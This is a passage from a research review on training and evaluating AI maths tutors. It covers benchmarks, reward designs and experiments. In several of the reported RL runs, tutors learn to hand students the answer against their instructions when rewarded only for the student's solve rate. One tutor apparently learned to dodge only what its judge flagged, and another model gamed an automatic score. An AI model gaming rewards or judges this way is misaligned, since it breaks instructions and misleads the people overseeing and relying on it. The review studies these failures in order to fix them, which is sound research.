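- maths expertise, which covers solving word problems and breaking a solution into guiding questions
- student understanding, which covers judging whether a student's solution is right, finding its first mistake, and reaching the right answer after a student has proposed a wrong one
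- pedagogy, which covers writing the tutor's next message in an existing conversation

To score those messages, the researchers trained a small model on pairs of tutor replies to rate replies higher if they asked a guiding question or probed the student's understanding, and lower if they contained parts of the solution. On 482 test conversations, this scorer rated an expert teacher's reply above a novice tutor's 84% of the time. A model's scaffolding score is how often the scorer rates its message above the one the human teacher wrote.

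| Model | Kind | Solves the problem | Finds the first mistake | Scaffolding, short prompt | Scaffolding, detailed teaching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 70% | 29% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general | 91% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | general | 90% | 37% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | tutoring | 94% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| SocraticLM | tutoring | 73% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
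| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | maths | 88% | 47% | 6% | 7% |

All of these models are now old, and none of them is a reasoning model.

Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching. The best evidence is in the last two rows of the table, which compare Qwen2.5-Math with SocraticLM, a version of it trained further for tutoring. After that training, the model's scaffolding score rose by 33 points and its solving score fell by 15. The other rows fit the idea less well. The larger Llama model scored 21 points higher on solving than the smaller one and scaffolded about equally well. LearnLM, which Google built for teaching, was the best solver and also scaffolded well.

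Qwen2.5-Math is still a worrying case. The detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's scaffolding by 32 points and Qwen2.5-Math's by only one, so narrow specialisation in maths can apparently weaken a model's response to tutoring instructions as well as its default behaviour. But that specialisation included large amounts of mathematical text and many worked solutions, so the result doesn't show what a final-answer reward would do by itself.

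As Ai2 points out, the scorer is also biased toward scaffolding, whether or not the situation calls for it. A tutor who rightly explains something to a lost student would lose points.

### The same maths model after different tutoring data

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Solver to Tutor*, using a broader test, KMP-Bench, which covers maths from kindergarten to grade 8. The model continues a tutoring dialogue under instructions that name the teaching move to make, such as explaining an idea or setting a practice problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compares the model's message with a reference message. The general model Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.3, while its maths-trained version scored 30.8.

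The maths model was only slightly better than the general model at solving problems, scoring 83.2 against 82.2 on sequences of increasingly difficult questions. It was much worse at explaining (51.3 against 77.3), though a habit of giving solutions should harm that skill least. So its maths training may have weakened its conversation and instruction-following in general.

KMP-Bench does not compare reasoning models with other models. It uses DeepSeek-R1 only to check the problems for errors, alongside one other model.

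Shi and colleagues also examined 676 of DeepSeek-V3's losing messages. Only 4.8% failed because of a factual error, so better maths would have fixed few of them. About a third gave too much help or too little. In one, a student asked for a harder problem, and the tutor set one but then listed the order of operations and said the answer lay between 0 and 10. Another 23% asked a vague question, such as whether the student would like to try a step, when the instructions called for something definite like a demonstration.

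The most useful experiment in the study starts from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trains it on three different sets of tutoring data.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solving | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own instruction-trained version | 76.1 | 23.6 |
| trained on MathChat dialogues | 53.5 | 15.3 |
| trained on TutorChat dialogues | 57.7 | 31.9 |
| trained on the team's own dialogues, mixed with general conversations | 77.5 | 37.0 |

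Training on two of the datasets lowered the model's solving score by about 20 points, but training on the third didn't lower it, so learning to tutor doesn't inevitably reduce solving skill. The 208,000 general conversations in the third mixture may have preserved that skill. The team's dialogues came from nearly the same process as the test, which probably inflates the teaching score. Even so, that score stayed well below the 54.7 of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no special tutoring data.

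### Training for both at once

*OmniEdu* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models of three sizes on about 70,000 examples. About 46% were school subject questions with answers and explanations, and 20% were tutoring moves such as hints. The rest covered curriculum, diagnosing mistakes and general requests. Each example included one of 20 instructions describing the kind of reply wanted, so the models practised giving the full answer under one instruction and withholding it under another.

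The table shows scores before and after this training. Scaffolding is the MathTutorBench win rate, the Gaokao is China's university entrance exam, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model size | Scaffolding | Gaokao questions | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 20.4 → 75.8 | 89.0 → 90.5 | 55.8 → 56.0 |
| 9 billion weights | 14.0 → 75.3 | 92.9 → 93.7 | 57.1 → 61.6 |
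| 27 billion weights | 57.2 → 78.7 | 91.6 → 94.9 | 70.8 → 72.3 |

Scaffolding and problem-solving improved together at every model size, and instruction-following mostly held or improved. But on TutorBench's text questions, scores for explaining fell at all three sizes, from 69.7 to 65.7 in the largest model, while scores for giving hints rose, from 54.7 to 61.4. In that test, Scale Labs heavily penalizes a model for giving away the answer when the student wants only a hint. The conflict in these models was between explaining and giving hints, rather than between teaching and solving problems.

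The jumps in scaffolding scores probably overstate the benefit of the training. The two smaller models started as base models, so ordinary instruction training might also have raised their scores. Some of the training sources have names like "TutorBench-v6", and although Liang and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with the tests, the models could still have learned the tests' style. The training was also entirely supervised, with private reasoning left empty, so the results are not direct evidence about final-answer rewards.

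Liang and colleagues ran several companies' recent models through the same tests, and these results bear more directly on reasoning models.

| Model | Gaokao questions | Scaffolding, short prompt | Scaffolding, detailed teaching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0 | 10.5 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.9 | 20.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 6.3 | 33.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.8 | 77.9 | 83.2 |

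Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly equal at solving problems but about as far apart as possible in scaffolding. The percentages fit a sample of 190 conversations per model, so the margin of error is at most about 7 points, far too small to explain the scaffolding gap. The scorer's bias towards questions may explain some of the gap, but GPT-5.5 also gave more unneeded help than Claude or Gemini models in TutorMoments, which uses a different scoring method. So strong problem-solving skill doesn't determine how a model tutors by default.

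### Solving out of the student's sight

Models solve multi-step problems more reliably when they write out the steps. A model without private reasoning can only do this in its reply, so it has trouble checking a student's answer without revealing the solution. Every model in the original MathTutorBench comparison had this limitation, which may partly explain why solving and scaffolding seemed to conflict.

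A reasoning model can write "x is 7, the student forgot to multiply the 2" in its private reasoning and then reply, "Look at the bracket again." The student sees only the reply, so solving the problem in private doesn't give the answer away, and it may be what makes the hint good.

Reasoning training doesn't teach a model to keep the solution private, however, because the reward depends on the final answer appearing in the reply. Long reasoning can also move into the visible reply, as Zhu and colleagues found when training in non-thinking mode. They recommend that tests of reasoning training separate new capability from changes in how a model uses capability it already has. A tutoring test could do this by recording separately whether the model solved the problem privately and whether it told the student the solution.

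More private reasoning doesn't help with everything a tutor has to know. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking variants of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on judgements about school exercises. The thinking variant was worse at predicting which wrong answer students choose most often (40.2% against 47.9%), the kind of knowledge a tutor relies on to expect an answer like 3x − 2. It was slightly better at a more abstract judgement about the exercises. The paper suggests that the thinking variant overthinks the prediction task, which suits quick pattern-matching.

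### Rewarding the private reasoning itself

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, tested whether a tutor improves when its private reasoning is about teaching. They used GRPO on whole dialogues between a tutor and a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 10,000 maths problems. Each dialogue earned

reward = s + 0.75 × (p − 1) + 0.3 × (t − 0.6)

Here s is the share of eight attempts that the student gets right after the dialogue. The value of p is 1 if two judge models agree that the tutor was helpful and didn't give away the answer or key steps, and 0 otherwise. The value of t is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well the private reasoning considers the student and plans the teaching.

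If the student gets six of eight attempts right, both judges approve and the reasoning scores 0.8, the reward is 0.75 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.81. If the tutor gives the answer away, the reward drops to 0.06. The reasoning score can add at most 0.12 or subtract at most 0.18, so its effect is fairly small.

Lee and colleagues compared two prompts. The standard one is an instruction to guide the student without revealing the answer. The other adds the mathematician George Pólya's four steps for solving problems, which are to understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back.

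| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Replies that give away the answer | Replies judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private reasoning | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| Private reasoning, standard prompt | 0.281 | 0.180 | 0.730 |
| The same, with reasoning rewarded | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.764 |
| Private reasoning, Pólya prompt | 0.275 | 0.214 | 0.766 |
| The same, with reasoning rewarded | 0.294 | 0.172 | 0.776 |

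Lee and colleagues credit private reasoning with the large improvement between the first two rows. But the first row uses Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor, with no reward listed, while the other rows use a newer model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The improvement could therefore come from the newer model, the reward or the private reasoning.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how comparisons between separately trained models can mislead, although it studies "warm restraint", a conversational quality, rather than tutoring. Reasoning models looked much worse than separately trained chat models, but when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none got significantly worse with reasoning on and three got better.

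The fairer comparisons in Lee and colleagues' table, between rows with and without a reward for reasoning, show small differences. With the standard prompt, the reward changed almost nothing except the helpfulness score. With the Pólya prompt, the share of replies that gave away the answer fell from 21.4% to 17.2%, and the student's gain rose by about 2 points.

Without any of this training, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a gain of 0.390 with the Pólya prompt and gave the answer away in 11% of replies. Both results were better than the best trained tutor's. Gemini 3 Pro gave the answer away in about 40% of replies, and the student gained little. Strong solvers again differed widely, this time with a prompt that told all of them not to reveal the answer.

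About 37% of the tutors' private reasoning was mathematical, compared with 26% to 30% of their visible replies, and the share hardly changed when the reasoning earned a reward. The reasoning was about twice as long as the reply. So the tutors did more maths in private than in front of the student, but most of their private reasoning was about something else. In an illustration in the paper, the tutor thinks, "Student is guessing. Slow them down and orient them to the problem."

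It isn't clear how much this planning shapes the reply. A tutor could learn to write reasoning that the judge rewards but that doesn't affect its reply. Cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did with maths and puzzle problems, would show whether the hint depends on it.

These models lost little subject knowledge when they learned to tutor. Their subject knowledge score on a separate set of education questions fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points, but it had started at only 23.2%, which left little room for a larger drop. In other experiments, tutors trained by reinforcement learning have kept their accuracy on maths problems.

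### Whether the conflict is built in

A tutor can't tell a student that x is 7 and also leave the student to find it in the same reply, so it has to choose between the two in each message. But it can still be good at both solving problems and coaching. If a model had to give up one skill to gain the other, the trade-off should have been clearest in the smallest OmniEdu model, but that model improved at both.

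The losses seem to come from the content of the training. Maths specialisation left Qwen2.5-Math almost unable to scaffold, and poorly chosen tutoring data reduced its solving accuracy. Reasoning training that consists only of posed problems is similarly narrow, so some loss of coaching ability is plausible. But these comparisons can't show whether the reward caused GPT-5.6 Sol's low scaffolding score, or whether Claude Opus 5 scores well because other training offset the reward's effect.

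How much better problem solving helps a tutor depends on the student's problem. Current models already handle school maths, so further reasoning training has little to add there, and if it strengthened a model's habit of solving problems itself, it would mostly make it a worse tutor. The benefit should be larger in university courses, where a model may still misjudge a proof or miss a student's subtle error. TutorMoments, MathTutorBench and KMP-Bench mostly stop at about grade 8, so they are unlikely to detect this benefit.

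## What happens when a tutor is rewarded for the student's correct answer

The comparisons between finished models don't isolate the effect of the reward, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues came much closer. They trained the same starting model several times to tutor a simulated student, varying how heavily the reward punished bad teaching. In one run, the reward depended almost entirely on whether the student got the right answer.

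### A reward for the student's answer

The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights stayed fixed. The 10,000 training problems each had a single numerical answer. Working alone, the student was right about 25% of the time on these problems, and the tutor's model about 66%. The tutor was instructed to guide the student to a complete understanding and never to reveal the answer.

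For each problem, the tutor held eight separate dialogues of up to 16 messages. After each one, the student wrote eight solutions to the same problem with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct solutions is the solve rate, s. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged the dialogue four times: twice for giving away the solution and twice for helpfulness, which ruled out long messages and tutors who did most of the talking. A dialogue passed only if all four verdicts were favourable. The reward was then

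reward = s, if the dialogue passed

reward = s − λ, if the dialogue failed

where λ is a penalty that the researchers chose before each run. They also added small rewards for format, such as 0.1 for ending the dialogue before the limit. GRPO gave all of the tutor's words in a dialogue the same advantage and ignored the student's words.

When λ is 0, the judges have no influence. This is essentially a final-answer reward, except that the program checks the student's answer instead of the model's own.

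### When telling pays

Suppose the student gets 90% of its solutions right after the tutor states the solution, and 50% right after a dialogue of hints and questions. Suppose also that the judges accept the dialogue but reject stating the solution, which subtracts λ from the tutor's reward. Stating the solution then earns 0.9 − λ and the dialogue earns 0.5, so stating the solution earns more when λ is below 0.4.

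GRPO makes this switch abrupt because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the tutor tells in four of its eight dialogues and guides in the other four, each telling dialogue gets an advantage of +1 for any λ below 0.4 and −1 for any λ above it. On this problem, a penalty of 0.3 therefore discourages telling no more than no penalty does.

The break-even λ is the gap between the two solve rates, so it differs from problem to problem. Where hints barely help, the solve rate might be 0.9 with telling and 0.1 with guiding, so λ would have to exceed 0.8 for guiding to earn more reward. Raising λ should therefore increase the number of problems where guiding earns more. Above 1, guiding should always earn more, since two solve rates can't differ by more than 1.

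If all eight dialogues fail, however, each loses λ and so does the group's mean, so the penalty cancels out. The tutor then learns from the solve rates alone, and the dialogue that gave away the most probably comes out ahead. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version of the reward, in which every failed dialogue scores −λ whatever the student does afterwards. If all eight dialogues fail under this version, each has an advantage of zero, and the tutor gains nothing by giving away the answer.

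### What each penalty produced

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems with the same simulated student and a different judge, Gemma 3 27B. The last column of the table shows the change in the student's success rate from before the dialogue to after it, in percentage points. Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash was not part of the training and is included for comparison.

| Tutor | Dialogues with handover | Rise in student's solve rate |
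|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| λ = 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 5.3% | 12.6 |
| Hard version, solve rate removed | 3.4% | 7.6 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 0.9% | 4.3 |

Without a penalty, the rate at which the tutor gave away the answer tripled, although the prompt still forbade it. The tutor became less likely to follow that instruction during training, as the studies of thinking leakage suggested could happen. In one dialogue, the student had to find the sum of all x for which (x² − 5x + 5) raised to the power x² + 4x − 60 equals 1. In its first message, the tutor worked through the cases and boxed the answer, 3.

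The size of the gain is consistent with the student copying the tutor's answers. A student that only copies can't do much better than its tutor. Here, a student that starts at about 25% and gains 36 points ends at about 61%, close to the 66% that the tutor's model scored on such problems before training.

A penalty of 0.5 brought handover down to 25.1%, slightly below where it started, while the student kept 30.9 of the 36.2 points. So on this measure most of the benefit was available without more telling, which is encouraging for training tutors this way.

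Handover did not fall steadily as the penalty increased. The rate was 10.6% at λ = 0.75 and 18.4% at λ = 1.0. Sampling error on 500 dialogues is only about 3 points either way, so the difference probably comes from chance variation between training runs. Some handover remained even when λ was above 1. The training judge may have missed some cases, and some handover may have persisted because the penalty cancels out in groups where every dialogue failed.

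### What withholding costs

When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the solve rate from the hard version and left only the judges' verdicts, the tutor rarely gave anything away. But the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor or with the solve rate included (12.6 points). LearnLM 2.0 Flash gave away even less, and the student gained only 4.3 points. The judges' verdicts alone gave the tutor little incentive to offer useful hints, which the solve rate had rewarded.

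It's unclear how much of that lost gain was learning, because the student is tested on the same problem while it can still see the tutor's messages, and a copied answer gets full credit. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *UCO*, arguing that a reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish a student who understands from one who guesses or echoes the teacher. They also object that a single score at the end of a dialogue doesn't show which of the tutor's messages helped.

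A student can answer correctly even when the tutor's advice is wrong. In *StudentSim* (2026), researchers rewarded a chess tutor for the move that a simulated student chose after reading its advice. The paper reports that when GPT-5.4 played the student, the resulting tutor scored lower on accuracy with competitive chess players than a tutor with no reinforcement learning, because it made severe factual errors much more often. One possible reason is that a strong simulated student can find a good move despite bad advice, so the tutor is still rewarded.

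The judges in the reward are instructed to check teaching style and whether the tutor gives away solutions, but not whether the tutor's mathematics is right. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a dialogue by their λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, a student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key, gets 9, and must find what the right key would have given. The original number was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor told the student that the original number must be 9², asked for the value of 9², and then congratulated the student on the final answer of 81. This kind of mistake does lower the solve rate, since a student who repeats 81 fails the test.

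No human student or teacher took part in any of this training or testing, and automatic scores for teaching can become badly misleading once a model is trained on them. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a model towards a score for how well a sequence of learning activities suits the learner. On the cases they set out to correct, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Thirty-one trained educators rated the activities without knowing which version they were reading, and their average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had found the single best-scoring choice for each decision and repeated it in every activity. This was supervised training on a different task, so it is weak evidence about handover rates, but it is a reason to want human ratings before trusting a tutor trained and graded by models.

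### The tutor's own problem-solving

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also checked whether learning to tutor had damaged the model's other abilities. They compared the hard-version tutor with a model they had trained to imitate the dialogues the judges accepted, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Test | Before training | Tutor trained by reinforcement learning | Tutor trained by imitation |
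|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.9 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 86.8 | 86.1 | 79.5 |
| MATH500 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 66.0 |

The tutor trained by reinforcement learning lost at most 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error for a test of 500 problems. Training by imitation lowered scores by 7 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH500.

The researchers conclude that their method preserves reasoning, but these three tests cover only the hard version at λ = 1.0. On MathTutorBench's word problems, the model solved 87% before training, 86% after training with λ = 0, 79% with λ = 0.75 and 83% with λ = 1.25. The tutors that learned to hold back answers therefore lost some solving accuracy on this test, while the λ = 0 tutor, which learned to give answers away, lost almost none.

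### How this differs from reasoning training

Unlike in reasoning training, a student replies to the tutor's questions, and a good question can earn a high reward if the student goes on to solve the problem. Guiding earned less reward only because telling raised the solve rate more.

The untrained tutor also withheld the full solution in about 70% of its dialogues, because its prompt asked it to, so GRPO had many hints and questions to compare with full solutions. When the full solutions scored higher, GRPO directly made the hints less likely. In reasoning training, bare hints are probably too rare for this to happen often.

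The λ = 0 run is therefore good evidence that an answer-only reward can cause handover, and can do so quickly, since each run made only about 300 updates and used about a fifth of the training problems. That result is not evidence that training a model to solve maths problems causes handover, because no run trained a model that way and then tested it as a tutor.

The experiment includes a small test of whether the handover habit spreads to other settings. In MathTutorBench's single-reply scaffolding test, the λ = 0 tutor beat the human teacher's reply 39% of the time, compared with 37% for the untrained model. These replies were therefore about as good as before training, even though training had raised handover to nearly 90% in one setting.

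The test may have missed the change, as single-reply tests did with Qwen3-14B. But the same scoring model did detect a change in the λ = 0 tutor's own dialogues, where the tutor's average score fell from −0.2 to −2.8. I think the test result is only weak evidence against the third claim, that the solving habit spreads to other requests, because a tutor that gives the solution in its opening message may behave differently when it joins a conversation halfway.

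### The 2026 retest

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues retested the released tutor, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, and found a much smaller improvement than in 2025. It handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues (95% interval 79% to 86%), against 93% (91% to 95%) for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The intervals don't overlap, so the training had reduced handover, but only by about a tenth. In 2025, every tutor with a penalty had handed over the solution in about a quarter of dialogues or fewer. The retest can't be matched with one row of the 2025 results because the model's description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face doesn't give the λ.

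Most of this gap must come from differences in measurement, because the untrained model's rate also jumped between the two papers. Of the differences already described, the definition of handover probably matters most. The 2025 judge failed a tutor that gave the full answer early or walked through the solution without involving the student. The newer rule also fails a tutor that leaves the student only arithmetic. In the calculator dialogue, the tutor worked out that the original number was 9² and left the student to calculate it, which counted as good guidance in 2025 but would probably fail now.

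This suggests that the tutor learned to avoid what its training judge flagged. It stopped laying out whole solutions but kept doing the key steps for the student, which the judge often failed to flag. Two other changes may have contributed. The retest used a longer tutoring prompt than the one used in training, and some of what the tutor learned may depend on the original wording. Dialogues could also run to 21 messages, up from 16, which gave the tutor more chances to make a mistake.

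Macina and colleagues also tested the student on a new problem of the same kind, with the tutor's messages hidden. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement. The student gained 0.13 with the trained tutor and 0.14 with the untrained one. On the tutored problem, the gains were 0.22 and 0.18, with overlapping intervals. The 2025 training produced no visible benefit on a new problem. This is fairly weak evidence, since the measure barely separates tutors. The competent ones scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and even tutors that nearly always gave the solution away scored above 0.1.

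The retest does not overturn the λ = 0 result, because it did not include that tutor. It could hardly have detected the same effect anyway, since under the newer rule the untrained model already hands over the answer in 93% of dialogues, so a reward could add at most 7 points. To detect the effect, a repeat of the λ = 0 run would need either the looser definition or a starting model that holds back more often.

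## Training rewards that discourage giving away the solution

In the 2025 experiment, telling the student the answer increased the tutor's reward because the student tried the same problem again with the tutor's messages still in view. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues published a training method called EDUARDO that changes the test so that the tutor gains little when the student copies an answer.

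### A new problem, without the tutor's words

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each training problem with different numbers or a different story but the same solution method. For example, one original problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant uses 34,034 instead, and the answer is 50. Gemini then solved each variant again from scratch, and the researchers kept only the variants for which its two answers agreed, which left 8,671 pairs.

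A training dialogue goes like this:

1. Before any tutoring, the simulated student (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in 2025) attempts the variant 16 times.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem for up to 21 messages. The tutor has no answer key.
3. A program replaces every tutor message with the word "(hidden)" and leaves the student's own messages as they were.
4. The student attempts the variant 16 more times, with only this edited conversation to look back on.

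If *pre* and *post* are the shares of correct attempts before and after the dialogue, the learning gain is

gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre), if the student improved

gain = post − pre, if not

A student who goes from 0.25 to 0.55 makes up 0.30 of a possible 0.75, a gain of 0.40. A student who goes from 0.70 to 0.82 also gains 0.40, so the tutor gets the same reward for helping with easy problems as with hard ones.

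If the tutor just says "53" and the student thanks it, only the thanks remains after the program hides the tutor's messages, and 53 is the wrong answer to the variant anyway. To raise the gain, the tutor has to get the student to write down something reusable, such as dividing by small primes in turn.

The reward also includes two checks. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, votes three times on whether everything the tutor said was correct and three times on whether the tutor gave away the solution. A dialogue that fails either check gets a reward of −0.2, regardless of the student's gain. The correctness check covers the tutor's mathematics, which the judges in the 2025 training didn't assess. It also fails a tutor that dictates words for the student to repeat. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's messages,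 where the hiding step couldn't remove it.

This flat −0.2 penalty works like the "hard" version of the 2025 reward, which gave every failed dialogue the same score. But Macina and colleagues could use one small penalty for models of every size, because giving away the solution should no longer raise the gain much.

### Removing one part of the reward at a time

To see what each part of the recipe does, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights four times, once with the full recipe and three times with one part missing. The last column of the table shows how often the MathTutorBench scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's in real conversations from the MathDial collection.

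| Version | Dialogues with handover | Gain on the new problem | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 31% | 0.25 | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 61% | 0.23 | 65% |
| Student tested on the tutored problem | 47% | 0.23 | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible at the test | 13% (unreliable) | 0.24 | 65% |

Without the checks, handover doubled, but the student's gain hardly changed, with differences well within the margin of error of about ±0.04. The student improved by roughly the same amount whether it worked out the answer or copied it, and much of the improvement seems to come from its own attempts during the dialogue. Telling the student the solution and guiding it therefore each earn a reward of about 0.24 without the checks, so training favours neither. With the checks, telling earns −0.2 and guiding still earns about 0.24.

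The tutor kept giving away solutions even though hiding its words and changing the problem removed most of the benefit of doing so. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned".

The evidence for that claim is weaker than the table suggests. Each version had only one training run, at one model size. In the version that left the tutor's words visible, 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty and 40% of the dialogues hit the length limit, so we can learn very little from its 13%. The untrained model's handover rate is unreliable for the same reason, so we don't know how strong the tendency to give away solutions was before training. The 61% could reflect a tendency the model already had, or training could have increased it.

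Qwen3-14B is a better example of a habit going away. It gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues before the training and 32% after it. The high initial rate made training harder, because a group of dialogues that all fail the checks gives the update nothing to compare. If each dialogue had a 98% chance of failing, all 16 dialogues would have failed in about 72% of groups, but the remaining groups were evidently enough to change the model's behavior.

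If the researchers are right, the habit of solving the problem for the student would survive any later training that doesn't penalize it, whether it came from pretraining text, preference training or final-answer rewards. Following reasoning training with ordinary conversation training would then not remove the habit unless some of those conversations scored worse when the model solved the problem outright. The abstention experiments fit this, since models learned to say "I don't know" once a tenth of their training problems gave credit only for that answer.

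A penalty may not be enough, however. The version in the third row of the table kept both checks and still gave away the solution in 47% of dialogues. One possible reason is that when the test reuses the tutored problem, a student who has been led to write down the answer can copy it from its own messages, so the tutor is again rewarded for leading it there.

### What the largest tutor learned to do

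The largest EDUARDO model, which started from Qwen3.8-27B, gave away the solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training. The prompt in those dialogues forbids this, and the model already mostly followed it before training.

The training had a much larger effect under the plain TutorMoments prompt, which contains no such rule. Macina and colleagues replayed 100 moments with each model and had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the tutor's moves into the types that Zhang and colleagues defined.

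| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for a justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In the exercise about arithmetic sequences, the untrained model explained why the student's choice was right, while the trained model asked, "What's the key difference between Katie's sequence and Tom's?" The student then explained that one sequence adds two each time and the other multiplies by two.

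The drop in explaining and supplying answers is expected, because the checks directly penalize giving away the solution. The reward has no term for justification, but requests for it probably became more common because they get the student to put reasoning into its own messages, which are the only ones left at the test.

The tutor stopped setting independent work entirely. This is a serious loss, because stepping back is one way to push for rigor. Independent work helps on later problems, but each training dialogue covers only one. Whether a behaviour persists presumably depends on how it scores against the alternatives, not only on whether it is penalized. Nothing penalized setting independent work, but it took the place of a question that would have raised the gain, whereas telling did about as well as guiding. Hints are in the same position under a final-answer reward, since they may help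 a student a good deal and earn nothing.

The next table compares the trained tutor with the model it was trained from and with three of the companies' models. Each cell gives the percentage under the plain prompt, then under the evaluation-aware prompt.

| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO-27B | 96 → 98 | 44 → 67 | 76 → 86 |
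| Qwen3.8-27B, its starting point | 60 → 90 | 31 → 60 | 52 → 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83 → 98 | 48 → 92 | 67 → 97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94 → 92 | 31 → 83 | 75 → 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85 → 94 | 40 → 79 | 71 → 91 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B matches or slightly beats the best models, but a lead of a point or two means nothing with only 100 moments. With the longer prompt, the companies' models easily beat it on rigor. Training raised its scaffolding score by 36 points with the plain prompt and 8 with the longer one. It mostly changed what the model does without instructions on how to tutor, and had much less effect on what it can do with them.

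The model's accuracy at solving problems on MathTutorBench didn't change. It used about 155 tokens of private reasoning per message, compared with roughly 370 for Claude Opus 4.8. This is partly because the reward is designed to shrink when private reasoning exceeds 512 tokens per message.

### Blocking the answer without a penalty

*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, makes giving away the answer useless in another way. It puts a filter between the tutor and the student. The filter blocks any tutor message that contains the final answer and sends back a scripted complaint such as "Don't directly show me the answer." The student never sees the blocked message, so can't use it on the test.

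The filter also gives simulated students different needs. One kind of student accepts only messages that comment on its latest attempt, another only messages that set out the current subgoal, and another only comparisons of two approaches. The tutor must work out which kind it has from the student's complaints. When the researchers instead prompted students to have these preferences, the students mostly kept solving the problem whatever the tutor did.

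Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to tutor a much weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B. They rewarded the tutor for the student's improvement on the tutored problem, measured with the accepted messages still in view. They trained it on four kinds of student, one of which had no preference, and tested it on those four and three others. They also trained the same tutor with the 2025 reward. Working alone, the students got 36% of the test problems right.

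| Tutor | Student's accuracy after tutoring | Teaching score on MathTutorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 48.6% | 52.5% |
| Trained with the 2025 reward | 52.7% | 63.2% |
| Sherpa, students without preferences only | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Sherpa, four kinds of student | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.25 for blocked messages | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.5 | 57.5% | 66.0% |

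Two more training runs with different random seeds gave student accuracies of 66.8% and about 70.9%, which makes this result more reliable than one from a single run. The tutor also helped students built on other models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student, accuracy was 53.5% after lessons from the trained tutor and 37.5% after lessons from the untrained one.

It is harder to say how much of this is coaching. The filter checks only for the final answer, so worked steps get through. A message such as "so 3x = 21, what is x?" would pass, though Macina and colleagues would count it as handing over the solution. The student is then tested on the same problem and can still see those steps. After training, the tutor's messages were much more useful to the student but revealed the answer no less often. With students who had no preference, so that the answer filter was the main obstacle, 83.0%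 of messages got through before training and 82.5% after. Over the same lessons, the student's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 76.2%.

Sherpa and EDUARDO penalized different things, which may explain why the last two rows of the table seem to contradict EDUARDO. Xu and colleagues found that penalties made the tutor worse, while Macina and colleagues found that a tutor without them keeps telling. Sherpa's penalty also applied when a message didn't suit the student's hidden preference, which a tutor can't know at the start, so it may have punished reasonable guesses. EDUARDO's applies to errors and handover, which a tutor can avoid from its first message. The two teams also measured different things, as Sherpa's table has no handover rate. Sherpa's result is a reason to be careful about what a penalty covers, but it is weak evidence that telling would fade without one.

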